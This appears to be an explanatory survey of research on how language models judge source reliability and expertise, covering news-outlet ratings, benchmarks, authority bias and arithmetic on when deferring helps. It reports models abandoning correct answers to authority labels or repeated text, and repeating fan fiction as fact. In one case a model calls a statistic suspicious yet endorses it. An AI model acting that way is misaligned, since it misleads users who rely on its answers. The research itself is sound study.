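With profiles, the smaller model beat the larger model without them in three of these four comparisons. It won two of four in a more natural setting, where the peer models differed widely in ability but all tried to answer correctly. The larger model did better in all eight cases when it also used profiles. One test set had only 90 questions and the other, GPQA, only 40, so each GPQA question is worth 2.5 percentage points.

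The 4B model had also received reinforcement learning, while the 30B model had not. That difference doesn't explain the MMLU-Pro results, because the 4B model did at least as well with profiles before that training, scoring 84.4 and 90.0 per cent. On GPQA, reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's scores from 62.5 and 57.5 per cent to those in the table.

The trained 4B model, shown only the peers' answers, identified the reliable peer 96.7 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 52.5 per cent on GPQA, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It probably couldn't distinguish correct past GPQA answers from incorrect ones. This seriously limits the method, since a model most needs an expert's help on questions it can't answer itself.

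Models used the profiles. When the reliable peer suddenly gave a wrong answer and an unreliable one gave the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 97.8 to 66.7 per cent. A physician with an excellent record on drugs could mislead a model about contracts in the same way, although the change of subject would give some warning.

The profiles in these experiments don't appear to rate peers separately by subject. One log covers an accountant's liability for fraud, zinc supplements and a Tang dynasty poem, but the model is prompted for each peer's overall accuracy, and a typical profile is "5/5 Correct". Training gave no incentive to track accuracy by subject, because the reliable peer was the best on every subject and the model had to name only one peer to earn the reward.

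### Keeping a separate record for each subject

A model that can cite its sources can trace a claim to where it came from, which makes it possible to weigh the claim, but it still needs a measure of the source's reliability. A credibility label provides one, but a single label per source repeats the error of averaging across subjects. It gives the physician the same grade on a question about the antibiotic as on one about the house. Pan and colleagues' format could avoid this because it grades each document separately for each question, but someone would still have to work out how reliable the source is on that subject.

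A track record could provide this information, and the method of Zhou and colleagues would need only modest changes. The log could include one peer who is right about medicine and wrong about law, and another with the opposite record, so that their overall scores are equal. Training would reward the model for naming the best peer in each field. Zhou and colleagues propose a related change as future work, retrieving the parts of the log most relevant to the new question.

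Separate records also need more data. Laplace's rule estimates a speaker's accuracy as (correct answers + 1) / (questions + 2). Five correct answers out of five give 6/7, or 0.86, but if each question came from a different field, the estimate for each field would be only 2/3, or 0.67. With a log this short, a peer's overall record is useful evidence about each field, and a sensible model would combine the two. The physician's case is different because a model can draw on what it has read about the whole profession.

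Some current models can track a partner's performance separately for each type of job when they know that they should. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models, without further training, on 324 scenarios in which the models decided when to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. In one scenario, the partner's results on one type of job don't predict its performance on another. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of the 324 scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent. But the prompts describe how each partner's performance works, so a model doesn't have to discover for itself that success in one field is little evidence of success in another.

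## What models know about source reliability and how much they use it

Users who mention Reuters or an obscure website in a prompt rarely say how accurate it has been, so the model has to rely on what it learned about that source in training. Researchers have asked models to rate real sources and measured whether a source's name changes the models' answers. Most of this work concerns general reliability, but one experiment with scientific journals comes closer to testing competence in a particular domain.

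### Rating news outlets

News outlets suit this research because organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check publish reliability ratings for thousands of them. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate outlets. The models could rate most of them, though the larger models more often declined for lack of information. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), ChatGPT's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. ChatGPT evidently had some information about the outlets' reliability, but its ranking differed substantially from the experts'.

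Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B text from the homepages of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, a third of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. Their answers matched over 90 per cent of Media Bias/Fact Check's high and low credibility ratings, but the models differed from each other on outlets in the middle category. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of these unreliable, and Gemini about half.

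The errors had a political skew. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew equal samples of outlets from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating. All three models classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. They also tended to overrate unreliable centrist and left-leaning outlets. Because the comparison holds NewsGuard's rating fixed, a difference in average reliability between left and right can't explain the skew, unless NewsGuard's ratings are biased.

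The models also listed words from each homepage as influences on their verdicts. For unreliable outlets these included "deep state" and "fake news", but also "Trump" and "Biden", which indicate what an outlet covers, not how often it is right. The listed words may not be what determined the verdicts. Still, Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, which summarises later work by members of the same group, reports a similar pattern, in which people judged outlets by rhetoric, style and emotion, while models relied on words associated with reputation or ideology.

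### Whether reliability changes an answer

A model that can rate an outlet may still ignore the rating when it answers a question. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a benchmark called Learn2Discern, published in July 2026, to measure this. The model first answers a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. The next prompt says that a particular news outlet gave a certain number and asks what the model thinks now. That number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so it is usually false. The researchers then calculate:

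change = | first answer − second answer |

source discernment = rank correlation between the change and the outlet's reliability

A score of 1 would mean that more reliable outlets always produced larger changes. At 0, reliability would make no difference.

The 132 outlets included equal numbers with high and low reliability at each of three levels of popularity, so the researchers could separate the effects of reliability and popularity. Because reliability data by source and subject were not available at scale, they used only news outlets, and the benchmark measures whether models respond to an outlet's general reliability. Many of its questions, such as the one about Angola, are about subjects an outlet may never have covered.

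The table shows the results for all 13 models. Truth discernment is a similar correlation. It is higher when a model changes its answer more in response to numbers closer to the truth than its first answer was.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.04 |
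| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | −0.01 |

Reliability made almost no difference for any model, with an overall correlation of 0.03. Popularity had about twice as much influence, but its correlation was still only 0.07. Larger and newer models were mostly better at truth discernment but not consistently better at source discernment. GPT-5, for example, did much better than GPT-4o on truth discernment and worse on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a number is plausible, but that judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

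The measure itself could partly explain the low scores. The correlation pools all the questions, but answers about national statistics can change by thousands and answers about everyday objects by one or two, and this variation can hide the effect of a source. The researchers also compared outlets on the same question with the same multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change 51 or 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. However, this measure counts a tie as half a win, so a model that usually treated two outlets identically would score near 50 even if it favoured the more reliable one whenever it treated them differently.

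A model might also reasonably doubt that the outlet had made the claim, since only the user said so. The researchers tested this by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search. Source discernment did not change detectably. With 2,000 trials per condition, the margin of error was about 0.04, so the test rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

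### Wrong ratings and unused ratings

A model could score low because it misjudges the outlets or because it doesn't act on its judgements. The test mentioned earlier, in which models rated each outlet before answering again, helps to distinguish these explanations. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, while the changes in their answers had a correlation of only 0.089 with those scores. The changes followed the models' own ratings more closely, with a correlation of 0.46.

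Both problems are therefore substantial. If the models had followed their own ratings perfectly, the 0.089 could have risen only to about 0.41, because the ratings were often wrong. If the ratings had been perfect but the models had followed them as loosely as before, it would have been about 0.46. (These are rough estimates, which assume that reliability affects an answer only through the rating.)

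The 0.089 was an improvement on the plain prompt, so asking for a rating first helped. But the rating prompt also told the models to change their answers a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones. The 0.46 measures how well they followed that instruction, and is weak evidence of how they use their knowledge of sources without it. A different prompt told the models to treat the task as a Bayesian update. It also improved source discernment, but it made them change their answers too much and abandon correct ones more often.

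### Choosing between sources that disagree

In other experiments, models show clear and consistent preferences among sources. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables about an invented person, building or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's probability of choosing one answer:

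source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

The sources were also invented, so the models had no information about their records. Every model preferred information with a source to information without one. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Adding a "Can't be answered" option barely changed the ranking, and most models seldom chose it, although they had no firm basis for choosing either table.

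Government sources may have ranked first partly because of their domain competence. The researchers created agencies to suit each kind of subject, such as a civil registry for questions about people, and a civil registry should be more reliable than a newspaper on a date of birth. Swapping the agencies, so that the civil registry reported on a building's height, would show how much of the preference depended on the match. Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject, which could be another small effect of domain competence.

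The models in *Whose Facts Win?* generally ranked newspapers above individuals. As an example of expertise outweighing the type of source, the paper cites a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Repetition could reverse the preference for government. The researchers compared a government agency's table with information from social media users, presented in different ways:

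| How the social media information appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |

The models gave great weight to a second copy of the text and little to a second independent witness, although only the witness should count under the updating rule. Repeating information was enough to make all 13 models prefer it to the government's. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

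Training worked better. The researchers used an unmodified copy of Gemma 3 4B as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. With a prompt to consider credibility, the shift caused by repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. This model's original preference for government agencies over social media users was only 3.4 points, so even a consistent preference can be easy to override.

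### Preferences that change with the subject

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used real sources. They showed models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with equivalent content but different source labels, and asked which was better. The 12 models included GPT-4.1 mini and nano and small or medium-sized models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The larger ones had strong preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank news outlets similarly.

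The preferences depended on the subject, particularly for research papers. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of their comparisons on health and medicine, and 19 per cent on computer vision. Models also preferred ACL, a computational linguistics conference, to CVPR, a computer vision conference, for papers on linguistics, but preferred CVPR for papers on vision. Among shops, the electronics retailer Best Buy won 97 per cent of comparisons for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

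A single reliability score per source can't produce a reversal like the one between ACL and CVPR, so these models have learned which sources go with which subjects. The proposed test with two random tags would check for the same kind of reversal. But the prompts asked the models to recommend papers for a seminar, and a computer vision paper would be out of place in a medical journal. The models may have chosen the more fitting label without expecting its claims to be more accurate. Some choices also seem to follow prestige, as when the general science journal *PNAS* ranked highly in every field.

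With real news, the outlet's name could influence a model's choice more than the article's text. Khan and colleagues took coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side, and had models pick one article per event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

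It isn't clear how the models acquired these preferences. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large training corpora, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. Post-training seems to matter, because two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had clearly different preferences.

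### How strong preferences can have weak effects

These results look inconsistent with Learn2Discern, but the experiments set the source against different things and scored the outcome differently.

| Experiment | What the source competes with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Learn2Discern | The model's own answer | Whether changes follow expert reliability scores |
| *Whose Facts Win?* | An equally plausible claim from another source | How far source names change the answer probabilities |
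| Khan and colleagues | Equivalent content from another source | How often each source wins |

When two claims are equally plausible, even a small preference for one source can decide between them. Suppose a respected outlet's name doubles the odds that a model will adopt its claim. If the odds were even, the probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the model already had an answer and gave the outlet's claim only a 2 per cent chance, the probability rises to about 4 per cent. The same influence is therefore much harder to detect when the model already has an answer.

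This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Learn2Discern changed their answers in about half of all trials. The scoring also matters, because *Whose Facts Win?* and Khan and colleagues mainly measured whether models preferred some sources over others, so a model could score highly by consistently preferring the wrong ones. Learn2Discern gives credit only for preferences that agree with expert ratings. A model that favours well-known outlets over accurate ones would therefore score much better in the other experiments than in Learn2Discern. Both Learn2Discern and *Whose Facts Win?* found signs that models prefer popular sources.

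The prompts also differ. Khan and colleagues asked which story met higher journalistic standards, which could lead a model to take the outlet into account. In its plain prompt, Learn2Discern asked only for a number.

The newest model in Learn2Discern was GPT-5, from 2025. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models that Shapira and colleagues tested responded to how credible a source looked, but that experiment used multiple-choice questions. Finding out whether these models also distinguish between real outlets would require a new run of Learn2Discern.

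*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) directly compares how models treat an untrustworthy source on its own and alongside a better one. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy. The test's documents imitate sources ranging from Britannica to fan fiction, and contain invented facts about invented agencies, crimes and disasters. The prompts warn models to ignore untrustworthy documents. In one task, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, so the model should say it doesn't know. In another, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one contradict each other. In the third, the model has to write a summary without using facts from the untrustworthy source.

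The table shows error rates when the bad source was a piece of fan fiction and the good source, where there was one, was Britannica.

| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over a short story, but when only the story contained an answer, it repeated the story's figure as fact almost every time. It evidently distinguished fan fiction from more reliable sources, but didn't withhold an answer when fan fiction was all it had. Similarly, a model might prefer a lawyer's word to a physician's on the house sale, but still accept the physician's when no lawyer is available.

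All the models Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify the better sources when asked. Models trained to reason at length generally did better, apparently because they wrote down a judgement of each source before answering, but their answers did not always follow it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a fan fiction document was not factual, but its summary still included a grant programme that only that document mentioned.

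In the invented documents, bad sources also had a distinctive style, so the models could have recognised them without using the address. A further test used 413 pairs of real news articles that were more alike in style, with one article in each pair from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. The researchers inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3 per cent on the invented documents to 28.8 per cent on the news articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3 to 24.0 per cent. Most of Gemini's errors on the news articles were refusals to choose, and in some of these it said that Reuters was more trustworthy.

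Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models lack this skill because pretraining text usually comes without its source, and they propose including web addresses in training as a possible remedy.

### Sounding rigorous

Style can also make a claim persuasive when its content should count against it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers that a company keeps. In the most informative cases, one source disagreed with the other three. The researchers varied how that source presented its estimate and measured its influence:

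influence = (others' average − model's estimate) / (others' average − source's estimate)

An influence of 0 means the model sides with the majority, and 1 means it adopts the lone source's figure. In one example, the majority said about 82 per cent and the analyst said 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned to answer 52 to 55 per cent, which gives an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

Some of the statistics were impossible. With a sample of 2,400 customers and a retention rate near 75 per cent, a 95 per cent confidence interval should span about 3.5 percentage points. The analyst reported an interval of 0.06 points, more than 50 times too narrow. When given only this claim and asked for a statistical review, models identified the error 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Models other than GPT-5.4 also often identified an impossible correlation in the public health scenario. The models mostly missed an impossible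 p-value in the marketing scenario.

In the group chat, the same impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. The table shows the lone source's influence, averaged over the three scenarios. The last two columns show its influence when the models also had a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
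|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist helped models discriminate, since the gap between their responses to valid and impossible statistics widened in all six. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it made models sceptical of everything instead of selective. This fits the two larger Claude models, which also lost trust in valid statistics, but not GPT-5.4, which became much less receptive to impossible statistics while hardly changing its response to valid ones. The checklist is unrealistic, though, because a user would have to know in advance what might be wrong.

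Models that noticed the problem didn't always act on it. In the customer scenario, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in its written reasoning 29 per cent of the time, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases. Sonnet gave the answer above, which is close to the analyst's figure, after calling the interval suspicious.

Probes on Qwen and OLMo suggest why. A probe trained to recognise methodology that looks sound in one scenario also worked in the others, so the models seem to have a general representation of analytical style. Probes for valid numbers transferred between most scenarios when the models saw a claim alone, but did no better than chance in the group chat. This fits the earlier worry that models learn style more easily than accuracy.

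A source that described a method from the wrong field usually had no more influence than one that gave no method, even though it used technical language. The models could apparently distinguish, to some extent, which methods suit which subjects. This result concerns the content of a source's statement rather than the source's identity.

### How a news brand affects a model from inside

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, examined the internals of models that read images and text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether the outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. They measured the log-odds of "yes", which is 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely.

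With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same articles received an average score of +6.3 under the name of the *New York Times* and −4.6 under that of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Across eight outlets, the scores correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The correlation in Learn2Discern was only 0.41, but its 132 outlets included obscure ones and were much harder to rank than these eight famous ones, half of them tabloids and half respected newspapers or broadcasters. Even so, the model overrated the *Daily Mail*. Logos without readable names produced a similar ranking.

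Liao and Cao then rewrote the articles with either good sourcing or warning signs such as anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect on the score as the quality of the sourcing. A badly sourced article from a respected outlet still scored +1.6, while a well-sourced article from a tabloid scored −1.0. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered correctly, and the outlet had almost no effect on its answer.

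Liao and Cao interpret this as deference to the brand over the evidence. But their main question asked about the news source, so it was reasonable for the answer to depend mostly on the source. When they reworded the question, the ranking of outlets stayed stable but the strength of the effect changed.

To find where the model forms this judgement, they used activation patching. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed one outlet's screenshot, then inserted that activity, one layer at a time, while it processed another outlet's screenshot. The model has 28 layers, which process the input in sequence. Inserting activity from the early layers changed almost nothing, but from layers 19 to 21 onwards it increasingly moved the model's judgement of the second outlet's credibility towards its judgement of the first. The judgement formed at almost the same relative depth in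 InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family.

Adjusting the model's activity along a direction linked to low credibility reduced the advantage of respected outlets by 41 per cent. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89 per cent. Similar instructions failed in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, perhaps because telling a model not to be biased is less effective than telling it which evidence to use.

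The outlet's name had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models tested, which came from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA-OneVision and SmolVLM families. A named author had less effect than the sourcing in all seven. The adjustment also worked on outlets outside the original eight, so it seems to affect trust in news brands generally. It is still unclear whether a model represents a brand's competence separately for each subject. The scores varied little between articles on topics such as railways and vaccine storage, but these are all subjects a general newspaper covers.

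## How stated expertise changes a model's answer

A job title can describe anyone, unlike a news brand, which is informative only if the model has learned something about the outlet. Users often include a job title when they paste a colleague's opinion into a chatbot. Several experiments have attached titles such as "professor" or "board-certified physician" to a suggested answer and measured how far models follow it. The titles have a large effect, but almost every experiment gives the expert a question from their own field.

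### Seniority in medicine, law and mathematics

*Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights. After each multiple-choice question, the researchers added one line to tell the model which answer a certain kind of person favoured, without giving reasons. Each field had four ranks, which in mathematics ran from high-school student to professor. Every question appeared nine times, once without the line and twice for each rank, with the person endorsing the right answer one time and a wrong answer the other.

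The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model got 54.3 per cent right. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across the options.

| Endorser | Accuracy change, right answer endorsed | Accuracy change, wrong answer endorsed | Change in uncertainty, wrong answer endorsed |
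|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.26 |

The model's accuracy was 92.4 per cent when the physician endorsed the correct answer and 18.7 per cent when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A wrong endorsement from anyone more junior lowered the model's confidence in its answers, but one from the physician raised it.

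A first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy even when the student was right. Two Gemma models also lost accuracy on these questions when the student was right, and did slightly better when the student was wrong. They seem to have treated the endorsement as evidence against an answer, which would make sense only if first-year students did worse than guessing.

The pattern was similar on law exams. Gemma 3 12B scored 46 per cent unaided. Its score rose by 28.4 points when the most junior law student endorsed the correct answer and by 52.2 when a senior counsel did. When they endorsed a wrong answer, it fell by 14.7 and 39.7 points respectively.

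Qwen2.5-14B scored 18.1 points higher on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. A wrong hint shouldn't help, so the extra line may have changed how this model handled the question format. Its accuracy still fell steadily as the mistaken endorser's rank rose.

The paper also concludes that models trained to reason at length are about as susceptible as the others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reasoning models apparently had no chance to reason. The researchers read the models' probabilities for the options directly instead of letting them write an answer.

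Keeping the wording fixed was a sensible precaution. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) told eight older models that other physicians had rejected an answer that was actually correct. This misled the models more when the prompt described the physicians as experienced rather than inexperienced. But it mattered even more whether the prompt said that they "ruled out" the answer or only that they thought it might not be right.

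### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compares how experts, friends and other language models influence a model's answers. The researchers gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The prompt said that the user had asked one, three, five or nine others, who all gave the same answer. In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed, and the researchers examined the cases where the tested model changed its original answer.

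| Questions | Followed nine models that were wrong | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Changes that favoured an expert over a model | Changes that favoured a friend over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 16.0% | 36.5% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 15.5% | 39.0% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 38.7% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine models. The figures for following wrong advice include questions the tested model would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the tested models got 10 to 12 per cent of questions wrong without advice, so nine mistaken models added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and nine mistaken experts added about 25.

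The advice was designed to be right half the time, whoever gave it. Bajaj and Tiganj therefore describe the experts' extra influence as a response to the label alone. But a single prompt doesn't reveal that these experts are right only half the time. If each of the nine were right 60 per cent of the time and they erred independently, their agreement should multiply the odds of their answer by 1.5⁹, or about 38. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the opposite answer should then give the experts' answer a probability of 81 per cent. By that standard, models that followed the nine experts in little more than a third of such cases gave them too little weight, though the standard assumes that the user really had consulted nine experts.

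### When a specialist disagrees

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, distinguished answer changes that corrected a mistake from those that created one. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. A model first answered from the excerpt, then reconsidered after reading that another assistant had given the opposite answer. One version of the prompt described this assistant as a specialist in the question's field, and another gave no other information about it.

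Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, h the rate at which the model abandons correct answers and b the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Reconsidering improves a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects and h is the share of correct answers it abandons. A model that starts at 90 per cent accuracy must therefore be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one. In a version where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o mini corrected 70.0 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned only 27.7 per cent of its correct ones. But 91.8 per cent of its first answers were correct, so it gained 5.7 percentage points and lost 25.4, a net loss of 19.7.

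The next table gives the results when the other assistant offered no argument. Tang and Lin tested the four newer models separately, on 250 questions and with somewhat different prompts, so those results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

| Model | Questions | Correct answers abandoned, anonymous assistant | Correct answers abandoned, specialist | Wrong answers corrected, specialist | Accuracy change, specialist |
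|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,989 | 10.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,989 | 22.0% | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,989 | 12.6% | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,989 | 10.1% | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,989 | 8.0% | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 250 | 5.8% | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 250 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | −4.8 |
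| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 250 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 13.0% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 250 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 |

Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5 clearly lost accuracy. The changes for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 were too small to distinguish from zero.

Describing the other assistant as "specialized" did not always cause the drop in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy, but it abandoned nearly as many correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous, so its loss came mostly from the disagreement itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate when a specialist disagreed with it than when an anonymous assistant did.

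In the cleanest comparison, the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave identical arguments, and the prompts differed only in the sentence stating the specialisation. That sentence made three older models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. For the four newer models together, the increase was 2.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3. Stated expertise therefore does affect recent models, but only slightly when the specialist also gives reasons.

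### When deference improves answers

Researchers often call this behaviour authority bias, meaning deference to a source's apparent rank even when its claim is wrong. Despite the name, such deference isn't always a fault, since a listener who rightly trusts a good physician will also follow the physician's occasional mistakes, and do so with more confidence. Whether deference improves a listener's answers overall depends on how often the source is right.

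The DeepSeek-R1 figures make it possible to estimate this. If the physician is right with probability q, the model's expected accuracy is:

accuracy = q × 92.4% + (1 − q) × 18.7%

This exceeds the unaided 54.3 per cent whenever q is above 0.48. With a physician who is right 90 per cent of the time, the model would score 85 per cent. An unsure model therefore gains a lot by deferring to a good adviser.

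The same deference can lower the model's accuracy outside the physician's field. Suppose the model starts at 54.3 per cent on four-option legal questions, where the physician is only guessing (q = 0.25). If it follows the physician just as closely as before, its accuracy would fall to 37 per cent.

Tang and Lin's results also need this kind of adjustment. Their specialist always contradicted the model, and so was right only on the 10 to 17 per cent of questions that the model got wrong. Real specialists mostly agree with a model when it is right. If a model is right 87 per cent of the time, a specialist is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the specialist will be right in 74 per cent of their disagreements, so the model should usually defer to the specialist. The experiment is a good test of whether models can resist unsupported contradiction, but it can't reliably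 show how much accuracy they would lose by listening to real specialists.

Models adjust how much they defer to a specialist when the prompt describes the specialist's reliability. Grok 4.5 changed 8.0 per cent of its answers when the prompt mentioned a specialist without describing their reliability, 4.0 per cent when it included a warning that the specialist might be wrong, and 12.0 per cent when it included a statement that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly before. All five models that Tang and Lin tested this way showed the same order, although some of the differences were small.

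### Why rank is not the same as field

None of these results establishes a match effect, the extra weight a model gives a speaker when the question falls inside that speaker's field. *Who Endorsed It?* used each profession only on its own questions. Tang and Lin took the specialist's field from the question, and Bajaj and Tiganj used the phrase "domain experts" for every question, including moral judgements.

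Two very different models could therefore produce the same data. The invented figures below show how often each might follow a mistaken endorsement.

| Endorser and question | Model that responds only to rank | Model that also checks the field |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student, medicine | 10% | 10% |
| Physician, medicine | 40% | 40% |
| Medical student, law | 10% | 5% |
| Physician, law | 40% | 5% |

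The experiments on seniority cover the first two rows, where the models behave identically. Only the last two rows could separate them.

In one control, Tang and Lin told models that the other assistant had "no special expertise" in the question's field. GPT-4o mini then changed 7.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 10.4 per cent for an anonymous assistant and 18.6 per cent for a specialist. The model evidently responded to the statement. But when a physician gives an opinion on a house sale, the model has to infer the lack of expertise from the profession.

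A better test could reuse the questions from *Who Endorsed It?* but swap the endorsers, so that physicians endorse answers on the law exam and senior counsel endorse answers on the medical one. The drop in each expert's influence from the original pairing would measure the effect of matching expertise to subject. Swapping both professions matters because physicians might influence a model more than lawyers do on every subject.

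### Following a source and agreeing with a user

All of these experiments measured answers, so they don't show what happens inside a model when it defers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, examined this using trivia questions with one correct and one wrong option. They presented the wrong answer either in a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is [answer]" or as the view of a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure".

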